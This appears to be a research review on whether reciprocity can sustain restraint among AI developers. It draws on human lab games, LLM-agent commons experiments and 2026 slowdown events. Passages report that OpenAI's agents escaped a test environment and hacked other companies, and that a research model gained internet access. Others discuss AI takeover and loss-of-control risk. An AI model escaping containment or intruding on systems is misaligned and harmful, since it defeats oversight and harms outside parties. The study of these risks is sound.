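The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (p = 0.048), but this result was not significant in a model that left out first-round choices (p = 0.11). Being ahead did not have this effect after a player's own Unsafe choice. In a simpler model that did not separate these situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

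The setback rule may also account for some of the effect. Players who are behind risk nothing by choosing Unsafe unless they catch up, while the leader could lose the whole prize. Those who were behind may have chosen Unsafe because it carried little risk, whether or not they feared losing. In a real race, though, a company that is behind can still cause an accident.

### What the race leaves out

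In the race game, a winner who suffers a setback loses everything, but no one else is harmed, so a player who always chooses Safe is in no danger from setbacks. If one AI company's mistake could harm everyone, a company's own restraint would protect it only to the extent that its rivals also held back. The collective-risk game has a shared loss but no prize for coming first, so neither game has both.

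The race also had only two players, who could not talk, make promises or punish each other. In many of the earlier experiments, groups showed little restraint until they could talk. The race therefore shows how people behave under pressure when they cannot make an agreement, but it is poor evidence about whether an agreement would hold. Each player did see exactly what the other had done in every round, an advantage that many real rivals lack.

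### Promises backed by sanctions

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) had already modelled a similar two-player race in which players can promise to be safe. Their model uses a simulated population instead of human participants, and predicts which strategies spread when players tend to copy those that earn more.

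Safe development again costs more and goes more slowly. If Unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, two Unsafe racers earn the prize in two-thirds of the time if they escape disaster, so they do better than two Safe racers as long as the chance of disaster is below 33%. Above about 78%, Safe spreads without any help. Between these limits, both racers would be better off if both chose Safe, but Unsafe spreads anyway.

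Han and colleagues then let players commit to Safe before the race. The commitment takes effect only if both agree, and a player who refuses can choose Unsafe without penalty. If one player breaks the commitment, the other can slow them down but loses some speed by doing so.

| Strategy | Offers to commit | If both have committed | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed punisher | Yes | Safe, and punishes a breach | Unsafe |
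| Committed non-punisher | Yes | Safe | Unsafe |
| Cheat | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Open racer | No | – | Unsafe |
| Always safe | No | – | Safe |

Open racers dominate when the risk is low, committed punishers dominate in the lower part of the middle range, and always-safe players dominate above that. Commitment works in the middle range because refusing to commit brings no advantage. A committed punisher plays Unsafe against anyone who refuses, so an open racer never gets to exploit a Safe rival.

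Players who break a promise also lose out if punishment is efficient. In one version, punishment cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's only from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher pulls ahead. In another, it cuts the punisher's speed from 1 to 0, and some cheats survive. The results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing.

Han and colleagues compared this with a system that punishes all Unsafe development, whatever the players have promised. When such punishment was cheap and effective, it also suppressed Unsafe racing when the risk of disaster was below the 33% limit, which they call over-regulation. Whether it is over-regulation depends on whose losses count, and the model includes only the racers' own earnings. If a disaster also harmed other people, Safe could be the better choice at much lower risks.

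The model also assumes that players punish only real breaches, and never out of spite or revenge. People in experiments don't always punish this way, and false records alone made punishment unprofitable for some of Ambrus and Greiner's groups. With more than two racers, a single refusal to commit could matter more, because those who did commit would have to decide whether to hold back while the one who refused raced ahead. Han and colleagues modelled only pairs, though they expect their conclusions to extend to larger races.

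Fernández Domingos and Han propose adding commitments, monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns to their experiment. That would test whether people in a race make commitments when they can, and whether they keep them once a rival pulls ahead.

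## Do AI agents behave like people in these games?

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, increasingly work as agents that carry out tasks for people over many steps. Agents that draw on the same computers, websites or budgets face a commons problem. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation, groups of LLM agents managed renewable resources, and most groups failed to preserve the resources. Researchers have since tested language models on many of the laboratory games that people play, sometimes with identical rules. Each result applies to the particular models tested, which developers soon replace.

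### Talk

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, let agents send one another a single word before playing. The agents were Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. The first game was a four-player stag hunt, in which hunting together gives the highest payoff but is risky because the others might not join. When the four models played together, cooperation rose from 0% without messages to 96.7% with them.

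That is weak evidence that agents keep promises they would gain by breaking, because a stag hunt is a coordination game, where standard theory already predicts that cheap talk should help. The public goods game is a harder test. Madmoun and Lahlou ran a ten-round version with four players and punishment, and varied the factor by which they multiplied contributions before sharing them out.

| Multiplier | Messages | Share contributed | Average payoff |
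|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | No | 48% | 184.4 |
| 1.6 | Yes | 71% | 127.5 |
| 4.0 | No | 55% | 457.9 |
| 4.0 | Yes | 100% | 480.0 |

At a multiplier of 1.6, each token returns 0.4 to every player, as in the Zurich experiment. Talk raised contributions but cut payoffs by 31%. Each extra token contributed raises the group's total earnings, so the loss must have come from heavier punishment. Among people, by contrast, punishment tends to help more when players can talk. At a multiplier of 4.0, contributors get back every token they put in, so free riding gains them nothing. The perfect score is therefore not evidence that talk overcame a temptation to free ride.

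Madmoun and Lahlou compared talk with a curriculum of simpler games. Agents first played short prisoner's dilemmas and a three-round public goods game. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote strategic lessons, which the researchers added to the agents' instructions. In the final public goods game with punishment, these agents earned 27.4% less than agents with no curriculum. One agent reasoned from the lessons that everyone would defect, so it should defect first. The lessons caused the loss, since agents that played the same games but received bland advice instead earned more than those with no curriculum.

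The paper concludes that, for coordination problems, communication may be more reliable than a curriculum. But in the public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6, communication reduced payoffs about as much as the curriculum did.

### Punishment

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had agents play the game from the 16-city experiment, with the same stakes and price of punishment. He tested six sizes of one model family, Qwen 2.5, where size is the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

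| Parameters, billions | Last-round contribution, no punishment | Last-round contribution, with punishment | Extra punishment received per extra token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

Punishment slightly lowered the AI agents' contributions at every size. In humans, Teo finds that punishment raised contributions by about 12 tokens in the last round, though it did not raise them in Athens, Riyadh or Muscat.

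Three of the six models clearly punished higher contributors more, while the largest model punished lower contributors more. Revenge is the best-supported motive for punishing high contributors among people, but it does not explain why these three models did so. The correlation between being punished in one round and punishing in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12, and two of the three already punished high contributors in the first round. Teo considers the finding about targets unsettled because the choice of targets changed with the model's size and with the word used for punishment.

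Without punishment, the agents' contributions rose slightly over the rounds, while the St. Gallen students' fell by 0.91 tokens a round. Yet when Teo told the largest model what the others would give, its answers rose by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token from them, much as a human conditional cooperator's would. He concludes that the models retrieve a fixed level of cooperation for each type of game and do not revise it during play. But each group consisted of copies of one model, so it had no committed free rider whose low contributions could pull down the others'. Contributions might therefore have stayed level even if the agents did respond to one another.

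The models' last-round behaviour is better evidence for Teo's view. When told that the round was the last, the largest model almost always contributed its usual amount, whereas people usually give less. This may not hold for stronger models. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark of 25 models by Affonso in which models did defect in the last round.

### Adapting to risk and to other players

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) ran 3,950 collective-risk games with five models. It used Milinski's rules, in which each player's equal share of the target is 20 units, and varied the risk of loss from zero to 100%.

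| Model | Paid per player at zero risk | Paid at zero risk when told only its own payoff matters | Groups that reached the target, all risk levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 100% |

Human groups reached the target more often when the risk was higher, but four of the five models paid about an equal share at every positive risk, including risks too small to be worth averting. Strong risk aversion could explain that, but it can't explain why four models paid when there was no risk. Grok kept paying after its groups had reached the target. Qwen usually paid 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the last, so its groups fell just short of the target.

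In separate questions, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly identified which plan would earn more, and changed their answer as the risk changed. But their contributions stayed almost the same, so misunderstanding the stakes does not fully explain them.

Huynh and colleagues also grouped one agent with five programmed partners. When the partners always paid nothing, the group could not reach the target, and when they always paid the maximum, it did not need the agent's money. In both cases the agent should have paid nothing, but no model consistently did. An agent might pay early on while it learns how its partners behave, but Qwen and Grok paid another 8 to 16 units per game after the outcome was settled. Some of this overpayment may be due to arithmetic errors, since the agents had to add up the payments themselves.

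The paper's title is slightly overstated, because most of the models did adjust to their partners. In games where the partners contributed fixed amounts, the partners' behaviour explained 69% to 92% of the variation in four models' contributions, while the level of risk explained almost none. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units when playing with five copies of Grok, a generous contributor. The agents seldom responded to one another in the way that would have earned them the most.

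Mixed groups could fail even when most members were reliable. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

### Harvesting a commons and making rules

Like people who cannot talk, agents can deplete a commons they will need later. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of the same model share an electricity reserve for 24 rounds without communicating. They tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, and told each agent to maintain its own supply. All three models preserved the reserve when it could regrow as fast as they needed power. When their needs exceeded its maximum regrowth rate by 20%, 29 of 30 groups nearly emptied it.

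The agents could have avoided this by switching off flexible uses or contributing spare power. The researchers calculated that even selfish agents would have preserved the reserve if they had given enough weight to later rounds, so selfishness alone does not explain the loss.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let groups of five AI agents govern themselves while sharing a fishery for 12 rounds. The agents discussed rules, wrote them as short programs and voted on them by majority. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, Qwen 3.5 Flash and 122B, and Mistral Small 4 and Large 3. When fish were plentiful, 75% of groups with self-government lasted without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of groups without it. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.21 after correction for the number of tests).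 When the lake could not feed all five agents, 2.5% of groups with self-government lasted without anyone starving, and none did without it.

Those groups could have survived by expelling a member early. Agents often proposed this and then voted it down. In a controlled test of one expulsion rule, they voted for it 8% of the time when the ballot named the member who would be removed immediately, but 55% of the time when the removal would happen later. Human groups have also voted against enforcement that would have left them better off.

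Agreeing on a norm seems to help groups of agents last longer. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that harvested a renewable resource without knowing the formula for their payoffs. They could punish one another, learn from successful peers, and propose and vote on a shared norm. The researchers removed some of these options in tests with DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B. Groups that could vote but not learn from peers lasted 27 rounds on average, compared with 18 for groups that could learn from peers but not vote and 16 for groups that could do neither. A run ended when the resource collapsed or the first agent starved, so harvesting too little could also end it.

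More reasoning does not reliably produce restraint. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained to reason step by step become free riders in public goods games. In the electricity game, Gemini let the reserve fall an average of 46% below its most productive level, but only 10% below with more reasoning. GPT and Grok did no better with more reasoning. In Rehm's fishery, more reasoning raised survival under scarcity from 2.5% to 27.5%, in every case by reducing the number of members. Careful reasoning may favour free riding where contributing never leaves the contributor better off, and restraint where the same agents will need the resource again.

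### Hundreds of agents

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write complete strategies as computer code, which made very large groups practical to simulate. Half the instructions asked for strategies that served the group, and half for selfish ones. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instructions of users who earned more. The table shows where earnings settled, on a scale from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%).

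| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% |
| Common-pool resource | 91% | 15% |

In groups of 64, between 81% and 91% of users ended up with selfish instructions. But members of larger groups also had a stronger incentive to be selfish. In the public goods game, the experimenters doubled each contribution and divided it among all members, so a contributor got back half of it in a group of four and about 3% in a group of 64. The agents also could not talk, punish or tell one another apart. The collapse in cooperation therefore reflects the rules and the assumption that users copy high earners, as well as the models' strategies.

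Something similar may already be happening online. Willis and colleagues cite cases where programs collecting training data for language models sent so many requests to small code-hosting sites that some of the sites went down.

### Sensitivity to prompts

Small changes to the prompt, the text that gives an agent its instructions, can greatly change the results. In Rehm's fishery, a single sentence raised the share of agents voting for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. In the collective-risk game, deleting two hints about equal shares raised Qwen's average payment from 18 units to 35, and one rewording lowered Grok's from 35 to 21. The other three models' payments hardly changed in either test, so some findings depend less on the prompt's wording than others.

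An agent can also make valid moves without understanding the game. *Humans Are More Diverse*, the follow-up to the race experiment, tested this with Qwen2.5-7B. The model correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of questions that required updating the state of the race and 17% of questions about expected payoffs. With the words "safe" and "unsafe" replaced by the letters P and Q, changing the background story affected a Qwen model's choices when P meant safe, but not when Q did.

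### Have the models read about the games?

The classic experiments and their results have been in print for decades, so AI agents may repeat what they read about a game in training instead of working out what to do. Gupta and colleagues hid the payoffs partly for this reason. Huynh and colleagues removed the game's name and moral language from their prompt, and most models still paid when the risk was zero. The wording is therefore unlikely to be the cause, but a model could still recognise the game from its rules.

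Teo's largest model contributed 2 to 3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, as theory predicts, but its contributions barely changed in the last round. This would be expected if the model had learned that open-ended games go with cooperation, but not the reasoning behind the idea. An agent that reproduces a famous human result may therefore add little independent evidence for it.

### Can agents stand in for people?

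*Humans Are More Diverse* compared 340 people with seven models in the two-player race. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models (3-Flash, 3.1-Flash-Lite and 3.5-Flash-Lite) ranged from 73% to 83%.

GPT-5.4-nano matched the human average but played differently from people. A rival's last move was the best predictor of what people did next, while nothing predicted GPT-5.4-nano's choices well. People also varied more. When the researchers sorted the sequences of play into eleven common patterns, people showed all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 player fell into one of two. Running a model hundreds of times is therefore not equivalent to testing hundreds of people.

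The experiments are fairly direct evidence for someone who plans to deploy one of these models, because they test the model that would be deployed. They can show that an agent depletes a shared resource or fails when it plays alongside a different model, but the findings apply only under similar instructions and until a new version replaces the model.

Experiments with AI agents are much weaker evidence about the people who run companies. An agent has no savings or career at stake, and its values can be set in the prompt. For example, one sentence about its own payoff stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 from paying when the risk was zero. Executives answer to boards and investors, know their rivals by reputation and can change their minds about what they want. An agent told to play the head of an AI company faces those pressures only if someone writes them into the prompt, and its response would then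 partly reflect how they were described.

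## Could reciprocity and trust sustain restraint among AI developers?

On 12 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed a slower pace of AI development within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). No company can make the others slow down, so the companies face much the same problem as players in a commons game, but with far more at stake.

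Askell, Brundage and Hadfield had described the problem seven years earlier in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that competition could lead companies to invest too little in safety, even if all of them would prefer everyone to invest more. In their account, a company is more likely to cooperate if it trusts the others to do so, gains a lot when everyone cooperates, loses little by cooperating alone, gains little by exploiting others' restraint, and loses a lot when nobody cooperates. Four of these five conditions are about payoffs, so trust may not be enough if the payoffs favour racing.

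### What would the developers be sharing?

The closest thing to a common-pool resource in AI development is the safety margin, meaning how far safeguards and oversight stay ahead of what AI systems can do. Each more capable model uses up some of this margin, and safety research restores some of it. No company can stop its rivals from using up the margin.

Public trust is similar, because one company's accident can damage the whole industry. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every leading developer should act as if the incident had happened to it.

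The time gained by delaying is more like a public good. If one company's delay postpones dangerous capabilities, everyone gets extra time to prepare. But rivals can also use that time to catch up, so the company that delayed may lose its lead.

### Dilemma, assurance problem or race?

Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma because a company that slows down alone may lose to its rivals. That is also true of an assurance problem, in which each company would hold back if it were sure that the others would. In a prisoner's dilemma, a selfish company would race even if it knew that its rivals were holding back, so trust would solve only the assurance problem.

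The two-player race modelled by Han and colleagues can be either, depending on how likely unsafe development is to end in disaster. The table is calculated from their payoffs, leaving out the small sums that players earn along the way. It assumes that unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, and it sets each player's earnings per unit of time to 1 when both are safe.

| Chance of disaster | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Both unsafe |
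|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 2.4 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 75% | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.38 |

At a 20% risk, both players do better if both race. At 50%, they face a prisoner's dilemma, since each gains by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both were safe. At 75%, they face an assurance problem, because each does best by being safe if the other is safe. If unsafe development is s times as fast, the dilemma begins at a risk of 1 − 1/s and becomes an assurance problem at 1 − 1/(2s). With s = 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 67%. With s = 1.1, they are 9% and 55%. The second threshold is so high because of the prize for winning.

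The model treats disaster as a private loss. Suppose instead that a disaster would harm all five companies in a race, and that each company that races adds an independent 20% chance of one. A company that holds back cuts the risk from 20% to zero if the other four also hold back, but only from 67% to 59% if they race. When the harm is shared, restraint is therefore more worthwhile if others show it too, as in an assurance problem.

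Similar concerns arise in models of races between countries. Fernández Domingos and Han cite Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) among recent work on how uncertainty, information and competition can lead to risky deployment or too little investment in safety.

Developers and their critics also disagree about how much restraint is needed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) believes the right choices can make the risks "very small". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks this would take many years of slowdown. Companies that disagree this much may trust one another and still be unable to say which of them is showing too little restraint.

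### How the industry differs from the laboratory

| Condition | Typical laboratory game | AI developers in 2026 | Effect on restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | Four to eight, with no newcomers | A few leaders, with others months behind | Helps among the leaders, but outsiders limit it |
| Repeated contact | Many rounds with equal stakes | Frequent new models, but one could decide the race | Helps until a decisive lead seems close |
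| Talk | Free and often private | Public statements; private deals carry legal risk | Hinders |
| Visibility | Exact totals, sometimes exact choices | Releases are visible, most internal work is not | Hinders, unless outsiders can inspect |
| Punishment | Small fines aimed at one player | Criticism, lost recruits, government action | Weak between companies, stronger from governments |
| Harm | Falls on the players, often at a known point | Could fall on everyone, at an unknown point | Shared harm helps, uncertainty hinders |
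| Positions | Usually equal | Unequal leads and resources | Hinders |
| Outside duties | None | Investors and governments | Mixed |

The small number of leaders should help, since larger groups of firms had more trouble keeping to an agreement in the cartel experiments. But in his November essay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In the 25-token investment game, two outsiders could replace most of what a coalition of six held back. Amodei accepts a similar limit on restraint, arguing that if companies in democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them.

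Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply in *How to pace the US frontier* that a US slowdown would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have less capable US models to distil (train their own models on) and worse algorithms to steal. If followers depend on copying the leaders, they can't fully replace the progress the leaders give up, so the leaders' restraint slows AI development more than the coalition calculation suggests.

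AI companies deal with one another again with every new model, which gives them reasons to protect their reputations. Those reasons hold only while the companies care about later rounds. A company that expects its next model to build successors faster than rivals can follow may treat the next round as the last. Amodei wrote in September that AI was already starting to speed up its own development across the industry, so a good reputation may become less valuable just as restraint becomes more important.

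Outsiders can test a released model, but they can't easily tell how much a company is training internally. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's who would check whether a company keeps its commitments. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power and that an independent auditor verify the figures. In their example, a company devotes 64% of its computing power to research on making AI more capable. A rival could respond to a change in that share much as players in the experiments responded to one another's investments. The audits would have to be accurate, because even occasional false records made peer punishment less profitable in the laboratory.

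In the model by Han and colleagues, a company can punish a rival that breaks its word by slowing it down. Real companies have few lawful ways to slow a rival down. They can go back to racing, but this punishes everyone, including companies that kept their promises.

Amodei describes a milder sanction. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This requires almost nothing from Anthropic, and no company has to admit to punishing anyone. But it depends on recruits valuing the practice more than the salary or the chance to work at the leading company, and the only evidence that it works is Amodei's own account.

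Governments have stronger tools. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models unavailable for several weeks, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Outside penalties also had a better record than peer punishment in the review of commons experiments.

A disaster that threatens everyone gives each company some reason to hold back, but nobody knows how capable AI must be before it becomes that dangerous. Uncertainty about the threshold for disaster made cooperation collapse in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment. This is probably the most worrying laboratory result for AI developers, though the players could not hold a real discussion.

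**Unequal positions.** A leading company gives up its lead by slowing down, while a company that is behind may see any common limit as a way to keep it behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that developing AI without regard for safety is faster and easier, so those willing to abandon safety may win. It argues that officials in such a race could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

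In the experiments on team play, leaders who answered to a group were more competitive than individuals, and AI executives answer to investors with enormous sums at stake. But when Anthropic delayed its next model, its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence of how shareholders would react if Anthropic fell behind.

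Governments also encourage both restraint and competition. The US administration has held back releases, but it wants American companies to stay ahead of China. In September, President Trump rejected calls for regulation, although he signed a safety accord with the companies two weeks later.

### Talk and competition law

Communication was the most reliable aid to restraint in the commons experiments, but competition law also makes it the riskiest for AI developers to use. A joint slowdown in AI would give customers less, as a cartel does, but it might protect them and everyone else from a disaster.

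Six days after the September call, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would give subscribers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). As evidence, they cite the executives' public statements on 12 September and a July letter signed by senior employees. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

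Under US antitrust law, reciprocity falls between acting alone and making an agreement. Courts do not treat similar conduct alone as proof of an agreement, so a company can generally slow down after seeing a rival do so. Stating a conditional commitment clearly is legally riskier, because "we will slow down if you do" looks like an offer, and a rival's public reply might look like acceptance.

Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Officials were hostile to the idea:

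- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that he was giving his personal opinion.
- Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.
- The administration later called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

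Critics of big technology companies were also unsympathetic. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Antitrust law may leave more room for restraint than this suggests. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), antitrust experts considered what should happen if AI companies agreed to slow down for safety. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from antitrust agencies. One suggestion was a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a specific plan. Companies could get one without waiting for Congress.

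One of the experts cautioned that industries have often used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Another argued that the Supreme Court's decision in the *National Society of Professional Engineers* case may prevent agencies from weighing safety benefits against lost competition. If that is right, a sincere safety motive would not protect a slowdown agreement.

Until the agencies give guidance, companies have reason to keep their statements vague. Cartel experiments suggest that vagueness makes cooperation harder, because talk raised prices only when firms were explicit about their plans. A government rule avoids the problem, since companies can obey it without having to agree with one another.

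### What the companies did in 2026

The year's events offer a rough test of whether developers reciprocate. The last column lists only public steps.

| Step | Alone or conditional? | Could outsiders check it? | Did rivals match it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses, July to October | Alone | Mostly the company's own account | Apparently not |
| Employees' letter, July | A request to the government | No commitment to check | Staff of rival companies signed together |
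| Amodei's call, September | One step alone, the rest dependent on others | Yes, for the step taken alone | Public support the same day |
| White House accord, September | Joint and voluntary | Outside auditors due by 31 December | Six companies accepted the same duties |
| Paris Call, November | Joint and voluntary | Outside testing "where appropriate" | Google and Meta did not sign |
| Anthropic's delay, November | Alone | Partly, through embedded evaluators | Apparently not by 5 December |

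Altman said that the July break-ins had forced OpenAI to pause training. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) that OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some training in August. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a third pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It began eight days after Altman had endorsed Amodei's call, but OpenAI attributed it to the incident. These pauses show that a leading company can stop for a while without rivals promising to do the same, but they don't show reciprocity.

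In the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company was under pressure "not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. They wanted to prepare for future coordination, not to slow down immediately, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. John Schulman, another signatory, said he had signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. That could help with an assurance problem, where companies race because each is unsure what the others want, but the letter contained no commitments.

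In September, Amodei proposed three steps. Anthropic would give embedded evaluators access immediately, whatever its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote that "Dario is right", Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow its pace, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

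These replies were cheap talk. In an interview released that day, Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That was potentially costly, but he gave the interview before Amodei published his essay, so he was not responding to it. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported disagreement over the proposed slowdown within days.

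On 29 September, companies signed the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Amodei says the accord advocates steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators.

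This is the clearest case of a practice spreading from one company to its rivals. But the government brought them together, so reciprocity may have had little to do with it. The commitments Reuters described concern oversight and do not limit how fast companies can develop AI. They could still make later restraint easier to verify, if the auditors can see internal training.

Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call on 9 November. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signatories promised outside testing and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The agreement is a poor test of trust because signing committed them to little and refusing brought no penalty.

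On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He said the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic did not make it depend on what its rivals did. The company also said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future ones.

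No company publicly presented any of these pauses as a response to a rival's pause. This is only weak evidence against reciprocity, because the lawsuit gives companies good reason not to say they are matching a competitor. Rivals had also had less than a week to respond to Anthropic's delay.

### How much time did Anthropic's restraint buy?

Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week pretraining delay has a median effect of two to three days, about 5% to 7% of its length. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is much smaller than the delay because research continues at Anthropic while the training run is on hold.

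| Step | Estimated delay | Delay to what? |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 4 weeks | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | 3.5–5 months | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |

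The estimates for the waiting periods assume that the waits continue throughout the period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, got similar results for superintelligence, estimating that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results don't independently confirm the other estimates. In that model, researchers keep working with the best AI system already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

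Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial in such a close race. He and Lifland may both be right. A company can lose customers by releasing a product six weeks late, even if the delay barely changes when dangerous AI arrives. It can therefore make a real sacrifice while producing little of the benefit of restraint, as people who hold back alone in a commons usually do.

Larger steps might achieve more. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping research on AI capabilities at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI-driven progress, by about a year. They think even that would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and propose using the year to set up stronger rules.

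### The case that reciprocity can work

The heads of the few leading AI companies deal with one another repeatedly and say publicly that they would prefer a slower race. Employees of rival companies have signed the same statement. If many of these people are conditional cooperators, as most participants in contribution experiments seem to be, they may be waiting for evidence that others will hold back too.

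Small unilateral steps could supply that evidence. A company that waits 14 days before using a new model risks far less than one that stops for a year, and it can end the practice if nobody follows. Rivals can match the first step, and each company can lengthen its wait as outside evaluators confirm what the others are doing. Lifland sees some value in the 14-day wait just as practice. OpenAI has already survived several pauses, and Anthropic's investors did not revolt.

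A slowdown by the leading US companies would also slow Chinese developers, to the extent that they copy US models. Governments have also begun to talk. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

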